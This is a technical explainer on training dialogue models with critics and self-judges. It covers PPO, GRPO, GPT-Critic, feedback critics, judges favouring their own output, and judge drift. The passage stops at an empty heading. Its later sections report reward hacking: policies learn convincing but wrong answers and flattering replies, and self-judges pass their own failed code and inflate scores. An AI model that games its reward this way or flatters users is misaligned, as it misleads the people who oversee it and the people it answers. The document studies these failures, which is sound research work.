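PPO for dialogue uses both a reward model and a critic, and they have different roles. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the critic predicts that score at every token. The advantages are computed by comparing the score with the predictions. The critic is then trained on the score, while the reward model stays fixed. Ouyang and colleagues initialized InstructGPT's critic with the reward model's weights, but the two networks still had separate roles during training.

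Suppose the reward model gives the reply with the invented study a score of 0.2. The critic predicted 0.6 at the start, 0.7 after some sensible opening ideas, and 0.3 once the study appeared. With $\gamma=1$, the temporal-difference errors are +0.1 for the opening, −0.4 for the study and −0.1 for the rest. Their sum, −0.4, is the score minus the initial prediction. The critic attributes most of this shortfall to the study, although the reward model gave the whole reply a single score.

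A critic can't do this if the reward is mistaken. If a self-judge treats the made-up study as real and scores the reply 0.9, the critic will learn over many such replies to raise its estimate whenever a citation appears. Its estimates will then accurately predict the judge's mistaken scores.

GRPO has no critic and uses the group's average reward as its baseline. That average includes the reward of the reply being evaluated, so the baseline depends on the reply. This multiplies the expected update by $1-1/G$, a reduction of a quarter for a group of four, but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation is more of a problem because it gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards barely differ. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits that step to avoid biased gradients.

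A self-judge replaces the reward model, so it works with either algorithm. Pang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5 with PPO, using grades from a frozen copy of the policy. Kimi K2's update subtracts the group's average reward, so the system has no critic in the actor-critic sense, although one of its components is called a "critic".

### Sharing a network between actor and critic

An actor and a critic can share a network, with one output layer for actions and another for values. Researchers have studied this arrangement for longer than they have studied language models that judge their own responses. Most of the evidence comes from games, but it separates the benefits of sharing from the drawbacks more clearly.

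Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 video games that the agent sees as images. Sharing a network between the actor and the critic was crucial there. When they gave PPO two entirely separate networks, it did worse, because the features that help predict reward also help choose moves. They note that sharing is often unnecessary in environments with simpler inputs.

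But sharing also has two costs. The objectives can interfere with each other, however carefully developers weight them, and both have to train on the same data for the same number of passes. Phasic Policy Gradient avoids these costs by training in alternating phases:

1. In the policy phase, the actor trains with PPO, and a separate network serves as the critic.
2. In the auxiliary phase, after every 32 rounds of policy training, an extra value layer on the actor's network learns to predict the same rewards as the critic. This passes on useful features.

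The auxiliary phase minimizes

$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\theta}(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $\hat V_t$ is the value that the extra layer should predict and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the phase began. The divergence term keeps the agent's choices the same while its internal features change.

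The method learned more from the same amount of play than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game. One pass over each batch of data was about right for the policy, but extra passes of value training improved results, up to about six. PPO worked best with three passes for both, a compromise between the two. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to interference with the policy.

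A single network did almost as well, as long as the value objective could not change the shared weights during the policy phase. Controlling when each objective could alter the shared features therefore mattered more than keeping separate weights.

*DNA* (2022) offers a reason for the interference. The policy gradient is much noisier than the signal that trains the critic. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a joint network and a pair of separate networks on two tasks, making the training data for one task steadily noisier. The joint network's performance on the other task eventually fell, but the separate networks' performance did not.

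A language model has far more weights than these agents, so the size of the effect may be quite different. If it occurs, it matters more for a judge than for a critic. Interference from policy training can make a shared critic's estimates worse without changing the reward, but it changes the reward itself when the policy shares a network with a self-judge.

### GPT-Critic

*GPT-Critic* (Jang et al., 2022) applied a shared actor and critic to task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps a user do something specific, such as book a hotel. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in this setting had drifted away from human language, because the number of possible sentences is enormous and few of them make sense.

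The method uses GPT-2 and a fixed collection of conversations between people:

1. GPT-2 learns to imitate the conversations.
2. An extra output layer, the critic, learns the action value of each response in the data from temporal-difference errors. The rewards come from a program that checks whether the conversation met the user's goal.
3. At each turn, GPT-2 writes five alternative responses, and the one with the highest estimated value replaces the original.
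4. GPT-2 learns to imitate the revised conversations, and the process repeats from step 2.

Training the critic changes only its output layer. The shared layers change only when GPT-2 learns to imitate its own sentences, so the value objective can't interfere with text generation. Because the sentences are its own, its language also stays close to the original model's.

GPT-Critic's training loop closely resembles the one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where a model also writes several replies and trains on the ones it selects. But GPT-Critic selects replies using a critic trained on a program's evaluations. If the critic overrates a reply that leads to a failed booking, those evaluations will provide evidence against its estimate.

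The evidence is imperfect because picking the highest of five estimates favors replies that the critic happens to overrate. The estimate replaces the real reward, so these errors bias training. Revised conversations also keep the user's next line from the original conversation. If the old response asked about the date and the new one asks about the price, the user's recorded reply answers the wrong question.

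GPT-Critic improved on UBAR, the GPT-2 system it builds on, on MultiWOZ 2.0, a standard benchmark with domains such as hotels, restaurants and trains. The benchmark's combined score adds the BLEU score to the average of the two success percentages.

| System | Offers a suitable option | Answers every request | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 87.47% | 74.43% | 17.61 | 98.56 |
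| GPT-Critic | 90.07% | 76.63% | 17.83 | 101.13 |

Each kind of success improved by a modest 2 to 3 percentage points, with no loss of fluency by this measure.

### Credit across several turns

Critics are particularly useful for dialogue systems because a reply's effect often appears several turns later. Suppose a user says their career feels stale. One reply asks what has become dull about the job, and another immediately gives five tips. A judge given only these replies may well rate the tips higher because the question contains no advice.

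Now suppose the model receives a reward of 1 if the user is satisfied at the end of the conversation, and 0 otherwise. Users end up satisfied in 80% of conversations that begin with the question and 50% of those that begin with the tips, and the policy uses each opening equally often. An accurate critic therefore gives the initial state a value of 0.65. With $\gamma=1$, asking the question produces a temporal-difference error of +0.15, and giving the tips produces −0.15. If the model asks the question but then ignores the answer, and the expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the error of −0.4 applies to the later reply, and the error for the question remains +0.15.

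Prompting a judge to consider the rest of the conversation is a partial substitute. The judge must then predict how the user will react, and its predictions won't improve unless someone compares them with what users do.

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) builds on the observation that language models are poor at choosing a strategy mid-conversation but better at identifying one afterwards, once they can see how the other person responded. It uses this hindsight to rewrite weak conversations, then trains a dialogue agent on the results. A self-judge might likewise do better if it graded whole conversations and a critic divided the credit among the turns, though the judge's errors would carry over into the critic's estimates.

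Training still requires conversations. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *CHAI* that learning by trial and error with real people is costly, so they trained their agents on recorded human conversations instead.

Developers also have to choose whether an action is a single token or a whole reply. If each token is an action, information about a reward at the end of the conversation has to pass back through a very long sequence. *ArCHer*, a method for training language-model agents over several turns, reports that a token-level method took more than 10 days to converge on one task, while imitating the successful examples took less than a day. Treating each reply as an action shortens the sequence, but the critic then faces an enormous number of possible actions. *ArCHer* combines the two levels, using a critic that estimates the value of whole replies and a policy that learns token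 by token within each reply.

A critic is not the only way to divide credit. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, found that an extra network for action values made training less stable and more expensive, so they left it out. They instead learned a reward for each turn. For every conversation $\tau$, the turn rewards add up to a total,

$$J(\tau) = \sum_t R(o_t,a_t,g)$$

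where $o_t$ is the information available at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the system's response and $g$ is the user's goal. Training adjusts $R$ until the totals rank conversations in the same order as an automatic evaluation of the complete conversations. They then set the discount factor to 0, so that each response trains only on its own turn's reward.

Feng and colleagues' system reached a combined score of 106.83 on MultiWOZ 2.0, and about 107.2 with a different weighting of its training objectives, compared with 101.13 for GPT-Critic. The comparison somewhat favors their system because they also used the combined score to rank the training conversations. But ten people who rated responses at 50 turns also scored it higher than GPT-Critic for appropriateness and fluency.

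The learned turn reward does part of a critic's job, since it identifies the turns that tend to occur in successful conversations. But it also has some of a judge's weakness, because nothing corrects the turn rewards once the policy starts to train, whereas a critic would keep learning from how new conversations turn out.

### Critics that write feedback

In recent work on language models, "critic" often means a model that reads a draft and writes advice on how to improve it, which the policy uses to try again. This kind of critic does not estimate future reward, and it does not have to supply the reward.

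A written critique can give a model information that a numerical reward can't. Zhang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. It failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When they told it only that its answer was wrong, it solved 7% of these questions on a further attempt, and adding the correct final answer did not help. With a step-by-step critique from another model, it solved 55%. When every original answer to a question is wrong, their training method adds a solution corrected using a critique to the group of replies, so that GRPO has a correct answer to reinforce.

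An error in written advice has a different effect from an error in a reward, because advice changes which replies the policy produces, while the reward determines which of those replies training makes more probable. If the advice is bad but the reward is sound, the revised reply gets a low score and the error mainly wastes computation. If the model that writes the advice also grades the result, it is a judge, and the argument about the two replies applies fully to it.

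Two studies from 2026 trained a critic of this kind together with the policy. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) worked on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. Their policy and critic were separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the policy revised the draft once for each critique. A much larger judge, gpt-oss-120B, then scored each attempt from 1 to 10 on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

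GRPO trained the critic on these scores. A judge that did not see the critiques picked out revisions that were better than their drafts, and DPO trained the policy on each of these revisions paired with its draft. The table gives the policy's final scores on WritingBench.

| Source of the critiques | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, without special training | 75.41 |
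| Trained 8B critic, then frozen | 75.96 |
| 8B critic retrained as the policy changed | 76.72 |

The trained 8B critic was slightly more useful than a model 15 times its size. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the critic's fit with the policy, since advice only helps if the policy can carry it out. For example, a critic trained to help a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the same policy's score only to 74.62. The content of the advice also mattered. Before the policy was trained, revising a draft with a critique of that draft raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 without a critique and 0.55 with a critique of a different draft.

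The last step in the table is only 0.76 points, and a language model did the scoring. But three student annotators also compared the two policies' results on 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the policy trained with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the one with the frozen critic on 5. Eight prompts were ties, and one had no majority.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, did something similar for agents that shop on a simulated website, carry out household tasks in a text world, run virtual science experiments or search for answers. An outside evaluator scored each attempt. The critic saw the attempt and its score and wrote eight diagnoses, and the policy tried again with each. If the score rose from $s_o$ to $s_r$, the critic's reward was

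$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}\right)$$

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. The formula therefore gives the critic a larger reward for finding the small faults in nearly perfect attempts. The next table shows results for a policy based on Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
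| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| With a critic trained alongside the policy | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On the household and science tasks, training with the frozen critic worked less well than training with no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy's typical mistakes change during training, so that old advice becomes redundant or misleading and the policy relies on it too much. Bad advice can therefore lower performance as well as waste computing time, even when the reward is sound.

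In both studies, the rewards came from outside the two models being trained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evaluator a single point of failure. If its scores are biased, the critic may learn to write advice that exploits the bias, and the policy will follow that advice. They propose merging the evaluator and the critic into one model to keep the advice consistent with the scores. But if the merged model wrongly classified a nonexistent study as real, it could recommend citing the study and then reward the policy for doing so.

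## Replies that win the judge's approval without being better

A judge's score can differ from a reply's real quality because of random noise, a fixed bias, self-preference or exploitation. Some of these harm training much more than others.

Random noise is the mildest. It makes a self-judge score the same reply differently from one reading to the next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what happens when a developer selects replies by such scores. Let real quality $X$ and the noise be independent, let both follow a bell curve, and let the noise average zero. A reply with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

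$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better. Averaging three readings cuts the noise variance to a third and raises that figure to 1.5. Noise of this kind slows training down, but a higher score still means a better reply on average.

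Averaging a judge's repeated scores does not remove a fixed bias, because the bias affects every score in the same way. A judge might add half a point for every extra hundred words, or for a confident tone, and a long, warm reply that confidently cites an invented study would gain from both. Developers can correct a bias they know about. For example, they show the judge two replies in both orders to offset any preference based on position.

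Self-preference is a judge's bias toward its own writing. If a career counsellor and the judge model write equally good lists, and the model gives its own list a 4 and the counsellor's a 3, the extra point is self-preference.

Training can make a judge's rare errors common. Suppose a judge spots invented studies unless the citation names a university and a year, and one reply in a hundred contains such an invented citation. The flaw would barely lower the judge's score on a test before training. But those replies get undeservedly high scores, so training makes them more common, and they could end up as half of what the policy writes. A frozen judge would still do well on the original test, but that test would no longer represent the policy's replies. Training can't exploit purely random errors this way, because nothing in the text predicts them.

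### Does a judge have to recognize its own text to favor it?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked it to choose the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. The models favored their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged the results from both orders.

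Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. As the models got better at recognizing their own summaries, their preference for them rose roughly linearly. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, followed the same relationship. When the researchers put false names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one of the two collections of articles. The false names made no clear difference on the other collection, and had no effect on Llama 2's preferences on either. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

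Much of the apparent self-preference in such tests may be guesswork. A model that answers a question wrongly is often also bad at judging answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54%, only 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

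Over 37,448 comparisons, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, no self-preference remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another model's judgment. In other experiments, some real self-preference remained, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 19 points for the 72-billion-parameter version.

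The self-preference that remains could come from familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges overrate text they find easy to predict (text with low perplexity), whether or not they wrote it. A model's own output is usually easy for it to predict, so that output benefits even if the model doesn't recognize it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) extends this finding to model families. Judges gave each token of a reply from their own family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced judges' preference for their own family by 61%. The adjustment can't show that familiarity causes the preference, since a third factor might make a judge find a text both predictable and good.

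A judge can also favor a reply because it is labeled as the judge's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections that carried no trace of any model's style. Self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity, but it returned when they added labels naming the source. Judges gave their own selections an average of 5.16 when the label was true and 4.60 when it credited another model.

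Some judges favor their own output even when given a precise rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether code passed specific tests, which a program could check. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the failed tests in its own code and 2% of those in code from unrelated models. GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes, and they may be harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap. But on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code. GPT-5 was the extreme case, and some judges showed no self-preference. On medical conversations, the two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own replies than with those of other models.

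Pombal and colleagues also split the results for nine of the judges by whether they had recognized their own output. On the coding test, these judges excused failures in their own work 1.88 times as often as in unrelated models' work when they recognized it as theirs, and 0.72 times as often when they did not. On simple formatting instructions, recognition made almost no difference (1.16 times as often with recognition and 1.09 without). The study found only a weak link with predictability, which does not fit well with the familiarity explanation.

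A judge can therefore favor its own text without recognizing it, although recognition or a label sometimes strengthens the preference. In self-judged training, the reason for the preference matters more than its size. All the candidate replies in a group normally come from the same policy, so a bonus for being the judge's own text goes to all of them and cancels out in GRPO or in a preference pair. A bonus for familiar text doesn't cancel out, because the most predictable candidate gets the largest bonus. For the career question, that candidate is probably the generic list.

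### When the score rises and quality falls

Researchers first measured exploitation carefully in reward models that were separate from the policy. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI could not afford human labels for every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and scored the policy's replies with the large one. The small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

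The simplest case needs no training. The policy writes $n$ replies, and the small reward model picks the best. The large model's score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the policy's ordinary replies, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast errors eat into it. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, chosen here for illustration, picking the best of 16 replies gains 0.90. The best of 150 gains 1.00, which is the peak, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$.

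Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a small one, which surprised the researchers. The standard penalty for moving away from the reference policy worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the result at any given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model.

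The experiment's obvious weakness is that its "truth" was another reward model of the same design. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used human graders instead. A single model acted as judge, scoring a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and then as author, rewriting the essay. The model repeated this five times on each of 23 essays, under four settings, with no change to its weights. People with a background in the humanities graded the essays using the same rubric.

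When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the text, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge and the human raters continued to agree only on grammar and punctuation. Human scores for depth, detail and style leveled off after one revision or got worse. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the human scores eventually rose too.

A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to those of the human graders. The same weights could therefore produce accurate or inflated scores depending on the rest of the prompt. Scores were inflated when the author and judge saw the same amount of the history, but the inflation was not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Pan, He and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.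 This explanation is tentative because each setting had only 23 essays, but it gives developers a reason to limit what a model sees when it judges its own reply to the conversation and the reply itself.

### More convincing answers at the same accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model trained on its own verdicts learns to exploit them. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou compared the verdicts on 1,319 other questions with the true answers, which neither the judge nor the training had used.

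Zhou deliberately made the task hard by requiring the model to return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. This suppressed its reasoning and held its accuracy to about 21%. The trained results in the first two rows of the table are averages over three runs, and those in the other rows come from a single run.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the self-judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
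| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama together | 43.8% | 55.2% |

After training, the model judged almost all of its answers correct, but it was no better at mathematics. The share of answers it accepted exceeded the share that were right by 74 percentage points. Much of that gap existed before training, when it was 51 points, and training added the other 23.

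The policy and the judge were the same network, so a higher pass rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge the wrong answers on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes.

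A control run used DPO on the same data but rewarded answers that matched the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers changed by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from DPO.

The rows for Gemma and Llama are the most worrying for developers who hope to catch a self-judge's errors with a second judge. Neither model took part in the training, yet both accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards, though Llama's increase was modest. Requiring all three judges to agree did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed the whole panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

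Exploitation did not occur in every run. When Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, though the runs differed only in their random seed. Selecting outputs by the model's own judgment can produce the same effect without training. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one it judged best. As the number of programs it chose from increased from one to 16, the gap between its verdicts and real test results grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

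### The arithmetic of the gap

Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy. Let $F$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share $A(1-M)$ of all answers correctly and a share $(1-A)F$ by mistake. Subtracting the accuracy from their sum gives

$$\text{gap} = A(1-M) + (1-A)F - A = (1-A)\,F - A\,M$$

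If the policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, accuracy measured by the judge is 91%. The gap between measured and true accuracy is $0.8\times0.9-0.2\times0.05=0.71$. Roytburg and colleagues split self-preference in the same way, into undeserved credit for the judge's own answers and merit that the judge missed.

The same judge looks far better with a more capable policy. When the policy is right 80% of the time, the gap is $0.2\times0.9-0.8\times0.05=0.14$, although the judge still accepts nine in ten wrong answers. This helps to explain why the gap fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 when Zhou let the policy reason step by step, with accuracy between 76% and 88%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy was right 89% of the time, the judge was slightly too strict.

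Zhou also derives from the formula that the gap can never exceed $1-A$. This is true by definition, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable prediction. The gaps that training produced are more informative, reaching 0.74 out of a possible 0.79 when the policy could not reason and about half of the possible 0.16 in one test where it could.

The result thus applies mainly to policies that are often wrong. Suppressing a small model's reasoning is an artificial way to produce such a policy. But any policy is often wrong on questions at the edge of its ability, where self-judgment is most tempting because answer keys are scarce. On the coding problems, the small model reasoned freely, got 30% right and still had a gap of 0.28 before any selection. The positive results of Simonds and colleagues are consistent with this, since three of their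 four judging prompts ended in exploitation.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be careful did little. Zhou instructed it to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing reduced that to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was visible in both cases. It seems that a judge that has read a plausible solution tends to follow it instead of recomputing, and that committing to a result first prevents this.

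A similar approach had already helped GPT-4 in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Zhou adds that if the judge finds its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The judge was told to recompute the answer but still had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so it was not working independently.

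In the strictest version of this remedy, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers in three runs. The policy did not exploit the judge, but its accuracy did not improve either.

A judge that accepts only replies matching its own answer has to be able to solve the problem, so it no longer benefits from checking being easier than solving. Qwen3-4B could solve the problems, with 93% accuracy when it was free to work them out. On the coding problems, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Some of the benefit may come from extra room to think. In the experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved problems blind could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could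 write only 256.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* is a single-author preprint whose models have at most 14 billion parameters and whose training experiments are mostly about school mathematics. The true-answer control and the agreement across judges make the central finding credible for that setting, but nobody knows how large the effect would be in a leading model.

### Praise, agreement and safety

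Most conversational prompts have no exact answer that a judge could write down before reading the candidate replies. If a user asks for five tips to revive a stale career, the judge could write its own five first, but a matching reply would show only that the policy shares the judge's preferences. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric instead, and leaves this to future work. A rubric written in advance might require every cited study to exist. A persuasive reply could not change that requirement, though the judge might still mistake a fake study for a real one.

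A policy is likely to exploit praise and agreement because they are easy to produce and pleasant to read. Suppose a user shares a business plan with a fatal flaw. One reply admires the plan, and another points out the flaw. If the judge misses the flaw, the first reply will seem kinder and just as accurate, so training will favor it. Even if the policy produces such replies only occasionally and without intending to flatter, the rewards will make them common. Mixing in mathematics problems, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, would not reveal the judge's mistake.

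Developers can partly check for this by taking a question with a known answer, having the user insist on a wrong one, and seeing whether the judge prefers the reply that gives in. They can also plant an error in an essay and test whether the judge rewards the reply that mentions it. Like Zhou's true answers, these tests have to stay out of the training data, and they catch only the faults someone thought to test for.

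In safety, a small average gap can hide a serious failure. Suppose 2% of the policy's replies to messages describing heart attack symptoms fail to recommend emergency care. If the judge accepts 90% of those replies and rejects 2% of the good ones, the gap is $0.02\times0.9-0.98\times0.02=-0.002$. The judge's pass rate is then within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate, even though it accepts most of the dangerous replies. Developers need to measure the false-positive rate on dangerous replies separately, which requires enough examples of them.

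In medical conversations too, self-preference can be strongest where replies are hardest to check. Pombal and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on their own replies with the majority verdict of five models. Judges were especially lenient toward themselves on criteria about communication and emergency referrals. For emergency referrals, the odds that a judge would overrate its own reply rose by an extra factor of about 2.2, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.9. For communication, the factor was 6.5, but the range of 1.1 to 38 is too wide to say much about its size. Because the reference verdicts came from models rather than doctors, the comparison would miss any error that all five models share.

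Human approval is a better check than another model's vote, but it doesn't guarantee that a reply is correct. Zhou cites earlier research that found that people, like reward models, sometimes preferred a convincingly written reply to a correct one, and that training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators.

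## How the judge changes when the model is retrained

Drift is a change in a judge's standards caused by further training of its network. Exploitation can occur even when those standards stay fixed, because the policy can learn to satisfy a flawed standard. A self-judge that uses the policy's current weights can have both problems.

Let $s_t(y)$ be the score that the judge gives reply $y$ after $t$ rounds of training, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy at that point. The rise in the average score has two parts:

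$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_0] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s_0]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[s_t-s_0]$$

The part in parentheses uses the starting judge to compare new replies with old ones, so it measures real improvement and exploitation together. The last term measures drift by comparing two judges on the same replies. Developers can compute this term only if they keep the starting weights, as Zhou did to check whether the judge had become more lenient.

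### A judge that likes long replies

Suppose the best answer to the career question is 300 words long and deserves 8 points out of 10, and an answer $u$ hundred words longer deserves $8-0.1u^2$. The judge overrates length slightly, adding 0.1 points for every extra hundred words. It therefore gives its highest score to a 350-word answer, which deserves only 0.025 points less than the best one.

A frozen copy of this judge will reward 350-word replies however long training goes on. Suppose instead that the judge shares its weights with the policy, and each round of training on longer replies doubles the bonus. The doubling is only an illustration, and a real bias might grow more slowly or shrink. In each round, the policy learns to write replies of the length its judge scores highest.

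| Round | Frozen judge: length and true quality | Live judge: bonus per 100 words | Live judge: length and true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 words, 7.98 | 0.1 | 350 words, 7.98 |
| 2 | 350 words, 7.98 | 0.2 | 400 words, 7.90 |
| 3 | 350 words, 7.98 | 0.4 | 500 words, 7.60 |

After the third round, the live judge has a bonus of 0.8 and gives the 500-word replies 9.2 points. The starting judge gave the original 300-word replies 8 points and would give the new ones 7.8. The change in the replies lowered the score by 0.2 points, while drift in the judge raised it by 1.4, for a total rise of 1.2. Anyone watching only the live judge's scores would think the replies were steadily improving. A fourth round would produce 700-word replies with a true quality of 6.4.

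Something similar happened when Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Between the first and third rounds, the model's replies on AlpacaEval 2.0 grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. Its win rate rose from 26.1% to 28.4%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0%, close to the 23.5% it had before the loop began. The experiment didn't re-score old replies with the new judge, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from drift in the judge and how much from the model exploiting a bias the judge had from the start.

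### Frozen, live and copied judges

A frozen judge doesn't drift, but the policy can improve until the judge can no longer tell its better replies from its worse ones. Suppose the judge can tell a generic list of career tips from one sorted by cause, but not a good sorted list from an excellent one. Once the policy always sorts its lists, every reply gets the same grade, and the policy can't learn anything more from the grades. A judge that uses the policy's current weights might pick up the finer distinction as the policy does, or it might lose the one it could already make. The direct comparisons have had mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues got slightly better conversation from a frozen copy, while Ye and colleagues got better medical answers from the current weights.

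The usual compromise is to copy the policy's weights into the judge at intervals, as in the original self-rewarding experiment, where each trained model graded the next round. The judge then stays fixed while the policy trains. Developers can also test each new copy against human rankings before using it, and keep the old one if the new one does worse. But copying at intervals does not prevent drift by itself, since the judge that favored longer answers in the example was also fixed within each round.

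### Training the judge on its own judgments

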